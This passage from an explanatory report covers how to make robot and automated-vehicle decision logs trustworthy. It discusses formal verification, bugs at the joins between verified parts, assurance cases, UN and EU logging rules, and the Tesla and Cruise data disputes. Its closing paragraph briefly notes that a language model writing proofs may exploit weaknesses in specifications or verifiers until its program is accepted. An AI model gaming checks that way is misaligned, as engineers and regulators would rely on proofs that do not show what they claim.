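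Another substitute for the real world is a network that generates images. In a benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance as all five numbers vary within a small range. This is closer to what engineers want to know, because the requirement is about distance rather than pixels. But the generator becomes part of the trusted base, because the proof covers only pictures it can produce, and would not cover fog if the generator never produced a vehicle in fog.

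A log can therefore accurately record a detector's output even when that output is wrong about what is in the street, as happened in the Tempe crash. An investigator needs the original sensor data and a person to examine it.

### Logging what goes in and out

The usual response to these difficulties is to verify what surrounds the network and leave its internals unexplained. Suppose a robot has a detector network and a BDI agent with the rule "if the detector reports a person within 8 metres, stop". The recorder could store five items for each decision.

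| Item | Example | How an investigator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The camera image | Compare it with the stored hash |
| Network | The hash of its weights | Hash the manufacturer's saved copy |
| Output | "Person, 6 metres, score 0.93" | Replay the network |
| Rule | "Person within 8 metres: stop" | Check the rule's conditions against the output |
| Action | "Stop" | Compare it with the motor controller's own record |

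"The robot stopped because the detector reported a person" is then a faithful reason, and engineers can prove in advance that the agent always stops after such a report.

To connect this proof to safety, they must state what they assume about the detector. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* recommends extending its method of assumptions and guarantees to perception, using probabilities for components that will sometimes be wrong. For instance, the agent's proof might assume that the detector reports a person in at least 99% of daylight images that show one within 8 metres.

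Such an assumption is easy to misuse because misses are not independent. Successive images of the same person look much alike, so a detector that misses someone once is likely to miss them again, as happened in Tempe. With a 1% miss rate, three misses in a row are therefore much more likely than the one in a million that independence would imply. A per-encounter assumption would be better, for example that the detector reports at least 99.9% of people before they come within 8 metres. Even that would hold only for places and people similar to those in the tests.

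Engineers can reduce their reliance on the detector by adding a guard that can overrule it. For systems that learn by trial and error, the workshop report describes "shields", which provably keep the learner's actions within stated safety rules. A robot's guard might stop it whenever a laser scanner measures any object within 2 metres in its path. This rule doesn't need a definition of "pedestrian", so its specification can be exact. The log could then record the network's command to drive on, the guard's command to stop, and the distance that triggered the stop. However, the robot would also stop for harmless objects, such as a plastic bag.

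With this approach, a reader can't tell from the log whether the network was right for the wrong reason. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest images accurately but relied on irrelevant details. The inputs and outputs of such a system can look perfect until it is given images without those details. Similarly, a robot's detector might recognise road workers by their orange jackets and miss one who had taken the jacket off.

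However, if the log holds the images and identifies the weights, investigators can search for sufficient explanations or circuits after an accident instead of while the robot is running. A few hours per image is acceptable then. They can also edit the orange jacket out of an image and rerun the network. The manufacturer should not choose the method at that stage, because it could pick whichever valid explanation suited it best. The logging specification could prevent this by naming the search program, the order of the search and the range ε in advance.

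The approach also depends on being able to separate the network from the rest of the system at a useful point. Some robots use a single network that turns camera images directly into motor commands. The recorder can store the images and the commands, but the system has no detector output between them to log and no rule that refers to a person. A manufacturer that wants a log with checkable reasons may therefore have to use a separate detector, even if the single network drives better.

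## Joining the parts into a case for investigators and regulators

A robot that keeps its detector separate from its decision rules has several parts that engineers can verify one at a time, such as the agent, the recorder and the store, but an investigator needs a single conclusion about the whole log. Each proof has the form "if assumption A holds, this part guarantees G", so the proofs combine only if each part's guarantees imply the next part's assumptions.

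Suppose a model checker proves that the agent sends one correct entry for every decision, and a deductive proof shows that the recorder stores every entry of up to 4,096 bytes. A programmer later adds the agent's full list of beliefs to each entry, and some entries grow to 5,000 bytes. Both proofs remain valid, because the first doesn't depend on entry length and the second covers only shorter entries. But the recorder may cut off or drop the longest entries, which probably come from the most complicated situations.

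Assumptions can also be circular. If the agent and the recorder share a computer, the agent's proof may assume that the recorder never corrupts the agent's memory, and the recorder's proof may assume that the agent never corrupts the recorder's. This is acceptable for a safety property, which is a guarantee that something never happens. Neither component has corrupted the other's memory at the start, and if neither has done so up to a given step, the proofs show that neither will at the next step. The same reasoning fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If the agent starts sending only once the recorder is ready, and the recorder becomes ready only after the agent's first message, both wait forever without violating either guarantee.

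### Bugs at the joins

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers. They read the code, disturbed network and disk operations, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Effect |
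|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Nine made servers crash or hang |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two could make a tool report success wrongly |
| Specifications | 2 | The verifier could accept a program that gives wrong results |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate their data, and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports from four unverified systems. The systems differ too much to compare the totals directly, but the verified protocols seem to have been as reliable as their proofs implied.

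Several of the shim bugs have close equivalents in a robot's recorder.

| Bug | False assumption | Possible result in a recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi crashed repeatedly on restarting if its last log entry was incomplete | The disk writes each entry whole or not at all | The recorder fails to restart after a collision cuts its power |
| Verdi erased its old snapshot before safely writing the new one | No crash happens between the two steps | The recorder loses its earlier history |
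| Verdi ignored its snapshot after a temporary error in opening it | A file that won't open doesn't exist | The log appears to start after the restart |
| Chapar applied duplicated messages twice | The network delivers each message once | One emergency stop appears as two |
| Verdi ran extra commands hidden in a client's text | The text contains no line breaks | A user's command adds a false row to the log |

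One shim-layer bug arose in code generated from a verified program. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory for nested function calls and crashed. The proof did not cover memory use. A recorder sending a large backlog after days offline could fail the same way.

The specification bugs are harder to notice because the system may work perfectly. IronFleet's specification did not forbid its servers from carrying out the same request twice. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch off its protection against duplicates, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that, as they understood it, the property they had proved did not include this protection. An investigator and a manufacturer could similarly disagree about what "complete" means.

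The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program. It read the verifier's summary but missed a later message that the prover had crashed, so it could approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood.

To catch such faults, Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the joins that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One test makes random edits to break the program and checks that verification then fails. Engineers could similarly delete the line of a recorder's code that stores the triggering condition and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeded, the specification would not require the recorder to store that condition. Random edits took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to expose the gap in IronFleet, depending on the function, so an engineer who knows where to look would save a lot of computing.

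These were three research prototypes, and the search may have missed bugs elsewhere, but the difficulty persists. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in programs based on a formally specified protocol and attributes them to the step from specification to working code. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its examples fit the earlier findings.

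### What remains to trust

Even if every join is correct, the log still depends on things outside the proofs.

| Trusted component | Possible fault | Way to rely on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Dirt produces a false reading | Log a second type of sensor and the raw signals |
| Clock | Entries carry the wrong time | Compare it with an outside clock at each checkpoint |
| Operating system | Another program overwrites the recorder's memory | Use a verified kernel |
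| Compiler | The recorder's compiled code differs from its source | Use a verified compiler |
| Processor | A hardware fault changes a result | Run the calculation on two processors and compare |
| Proof tools | A tool accepts a false proof | Check the proof with a second tool |
| Specification | It leaves out something investigators need | Ask investigators to review it, and break the program on purpose |

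An operating system's kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of a small kernel, seL4, matches its specification. Later proofs cover the compiled code on certain processors and show that, in a correctly configured system, programs can affect one another only through channels the designer has allowed.

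An engineer could use seL4 to put the control program and the recorder in separate compartments, with a one-way channel from the program to the recorder. A bug in the control program could send bad entries but couldn't erase old ones. A bug in the recorder couldn't change the control program's memory, which is much of what passivity requires. In a US defence research programme, security experts who already controlled one compartment on an autonomous helicopter failed to break out of it.

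The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works, and they cover only certain processors and configurations. They also don't guarantee when each program will run. A busy recorder could slow the control program by competing for the processor or memory, so the engineer would need to analyze timing separately.

Verified compilers remove another assumption. CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code specifies. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Eleven of those bugs were in CompCert, all in parts that its proof did not then cover.

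However, adding a verified compiler such as CompCert creates a new join, because CopilotVerifier checks the generated code of runtime monitors using the output of a different compiler, Clang. If an engineer checked a monitor with CopilotVerifier and then compiled it with CompCert, the check would apply to the compiled program only if both compilers interpreted the C code in the same way. The engineer would no longer need to trust Clang's optimisations but would still have to trust its basic translation.

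### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case combines the proofs, tests and inspections that support a log's reliability. It breaks a main claim into supporting claims, gives the evidence for each, and states the assumptions. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is about safety. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with boxes for claims and evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the notation's use for an underwater robot that follows pipes and cables.

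The recorder needs its own case, even when the manufacturer has a safety case for the vehicle. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of work for the UK government, Chen and Hynd (2025) propose using recorded data to find inconsistencies between a vehicle's behaviour and the claims in its safety case. A faulty recorder could hide those inconsistencies.

Suppose the main claim is: "For the 24 hours before the accident, this log shows every task the robot's agent selected, the rule it used and the beliefs that satisfied the rule." The case might look like this:

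| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The logging specification covers tasks, rules and beliefs | Inspection by investigators, and a two-copy check | An ambiguous definition of "belief" |
| 2. The agent sends one correct entry for each selection | Model checking | An error in translating the program into the model |
| 3. Every entry reaches the recorder | Tests with lost messages, and serial numbers in the log | A gap in the numbers |
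| 4. The recorder keeps each entry for at least 24 hours, even if the power fails | Deductive proof, and tests that cut the power | A memory card that reports a write as finished too early |
| 5. Nobody has altered the entries | A hash chain, and checkpoints held by an insurer | No checkpoint since the accident |
| 6. The robot ran the verified software | A signed hash of the installed program | A stolen signing key |
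| 7. The time stamps are correct to within 100 milliseconds | Tests against an outside clock | A clock reset |

If each of the seven supporting claims had at most a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one was false would be at most 7%, even if the faults were related. In practice nobody has reliable figures for most of these claims, but the calculation still shows why strong proofs of six can't make up for a guess about the seventh.

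Engineers can prepare much of this evidence before the robot goes into service, but an investigator has to check claims 3, 5 and 6 again for the particular robot and day. If there were a gap in the serial numbers, the investigator could still use the surrounding entries but couldn't conclude anything from the missing one.

The main claim covers the agent's beliefs, which may be false. The manufacturer would need test evidence for its detector to claim that the log also shows what was in front of the robot. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) lists existing guidance for this, including AMLAS, a six-stage method for machine learning components, and UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of fully automated vehicles.

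A tidy assurance case can also persuade people of something false. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was already safe. A recorder's assurance case needs a reviewer who actively looks for flaws in it and doesn't work for the manufacturer.

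### What the rules require

A manufacturer may build such a case voluntarily, so it matters how much the rules require. A working group chaired by Winfield produced IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on transparency. According to IEEE (2022), the standard sets out measurable, testable levels of transparency. Chance and colleagues explain that a developer can use it to specify a planned system or assess an existing one. The levels run from 0 to 5 for each group of readers. For accident investigators, a higher level means more useful records and better access to them. A system can therefore reach a high level by keeping the right kinds of record, without a proof that those records match its decisions.

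UN Regulation 157, which is binding in countries that apply it, covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The 2023 version, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The recorder must log each time the lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Where relevant, it must also log the reason, such as a system failure or the driver unbuckling the seat belt.

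This is much closer to a logging specification than the draft EBB standard, which makes recording decisions optional. The recorder must log "at least" these events, which is a completeness requirement, but the recorder section has no matching rule against false entries. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version and retrieve the data after a crash, even if the car loses its main power supply. When the memory is full, the recorder discards the oldest data first. According to a note in the regulation, 2,500 time stamps correspond to six months of use, or about 14 a day.

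The time stamps may be wrong by up to one second, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres. If two events have the same time stamp, the log must show their order, but that order could still mislead an investigator. Suppose a driver grabs the wheel 50 milliseconds after a collision, and the software takes 100 milliseconds to detect the collision. The log could show the driver taking over before the collision.

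That order could matter for liability. Chen and Hynd explain that if the recorder shows the automated system was in control, the company authorised to put the car on British roads would be liable, rather than the person inside. UNECE reports that in 2022 a UN working party agreed that the recorder's main purposes were to monitor safety and to identify when the system was in control, rather than to establish liability. A one-second error that matters little in a count of events across a fleet could matter a great deal in court.

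Regulation 157 also conflicts with strict passivity. The lane-keeping system can start only if the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails on the way, the system must ask the driver to take over. Engineers could still prove a weaker property. Write status(R) for the signals by which the recorder, behaving in the way R, reports that it is working. Then for all inputs i and all recorder behaviours R and R′:

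status(R) = status(R′) implies B(i, R) = B(i, R′)

The recorder can therefore affect the car only through that one signal. This design is better suited to a car with a driver ready to take over than to a driverless car, which would need a safe way to stop.

To approve a car, officials record whether they have verified the recorder's performance after the driving tests. They do the same for the documents on data retrieval, integrity checks and protection against manipulation. The regulation doesn't ask for a proof that the log is accurate.

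In June 2026, a UN forum approved a broader set of forthcoming rules for driverless vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that vehicles must store safety-relevant data and make them available for oversight. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers must document a comprehensive safety case. One part of the rules, draft UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object.

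Recorders under the new rules will hold continuous data as well as a list of events. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* calls for this data to cover the vehicle's movement and sensors around events such as collisions. An amendment described by UNECE would also require camera images from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the images would have covered the whole period in which it misclassified her.

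CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data requirements would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. This seems overstated for the images alone. At ten images a second and the image size in the earlier camera example, 14 seconds takes about 21 megabytes per camera. Keeping continuous data from a whole fleet for years would cost far more.

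Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for certain remote biometric systems, and it doesn't require logs to include reasons for decisions. Other articles require the system's provider or user to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties begin in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. They mostly don't apply to cars, because separate laws govern vehicle approval.

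The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which could supply some of the missing detail. None of these rules appears to require a formal proof that a log is accurate, but such a proof could still serve as evidence in a safety case. A regulator could begin by asking manufacturers for a precise logging specification and a list of their assumptions.

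### Two disputes over vehicle data

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

The Washington Post reported that month on a long dispute over the car's data. Minutes after the crash, the car had sent video and other records to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have the data. A specialist working for the lawyers examined the car's computer and found evidence of the upload, and Tesla then located the records. The company denied hiding them on purpose.

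The car apparently sensed, wrote and sent the data successfully. The failure came in storing and reporting, because Tesla, which had an interest in the case, held the only intact copy and said it couldn't find it. A proof that the recorder was sound and complete would not have helped. A signed receipt from the server, containing a hash of the upload and with a copy of the receipt held by an insurer, would have shown at once that the data existed, though it could not have forced Tesla to hand the data over.

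A rule about where the data must remain might have helped more. Under Regulation 157, a recorder may overwrite old data only when its memory is full, so deleting data after an upload would break the rule. The regulation would not have applied here, because the car was in the US and Autopilot is a driver-assistance system. For the new recorders, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* states that data must be readily available through a publicly documented interface, whether stored on the vehicle or elsewhere.

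In the 2023 Cruise case, the software misclassified the collision, and the company's reports omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A proof about the recorder would not have prevented either failure. The regulator would have found the omission by comparing each report with the log, but only if it had its own access and knew what to look for.

Access to vehicle logs varies by country. The carmakers' association OICA complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that Regulation 157 sets no common requirements for data availability, access and retrieval. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency checks that manufacturers explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps them, according to its *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has asked to continue a streamlined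 version of its incident reporting for three more years. The system relies on companies to describe their own crashes.

### What verification costs

Formal proof has a reputation for taking too much work, and seL4 helps explain why. Its proof took about 20 person-years, including about nine spent on reusable tools and methods. According to slides from the University of Washington, Verdi's proof that its servers never carry out different commands at the same log position is about 30,000 lines long. The two verified storage systems by LeBlanc and colleagues, described earlier, needed much less proof per line of code.

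| System | Lines of running code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of code | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | About 200,000 | 23 | About 20 person-years |
| CapybaraKV | 5,531 | 14,255 | 2.6 | A team for a year and a half |
| CapybaraNS | 278 | 673 | 2.4 | About nine hours |

The storage systems use verifiers that find many proof steps automatically, whereas people wrote most of seL4's proof by hand. This automation adds to the trusted base because the verifiers rely on large, complicated solvers.

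Verifying a recorder with 2,000 lines of code would take about 4.6 person-years at seL4's rate and about 65 hours at CapybaraNS's. The true figure is probably between the two. The nine hours for CapybaraNS don't include work on its specification, and its programmers could use methods they had already developed for the larger system. Neither rate includes testing the joins or assembling an assurance case.

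Language models are reducing the cost of writing proofs. In *vericoding*, a 2025 benchmark in which models write programs with proofs from formal specifications, they succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages with built-in proof checking. Most of the tasks were far smaller than a recorder, but models have improved a great deal since then. The tools are also getting cheaper to build, as the AI-assisted verifier Vibecheck suggests. There seems to be no published figure yet for the cost of an AI-written proof of a complete robot recorder.

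A proof checker applies the same test whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so an AI-written proof doesn't require trust in the model. But a model that keeps changing a program until the verifier accepts it may exploit a weakness in the specification or the tools. A model optimizing for the shortest acceptable program could accidentally make a change like the one Fonseca and colleagues deliberately made to IronFleet. As proofs become easier to produce, engineers should therefore spend more of their time reading specifications and trying to break them.
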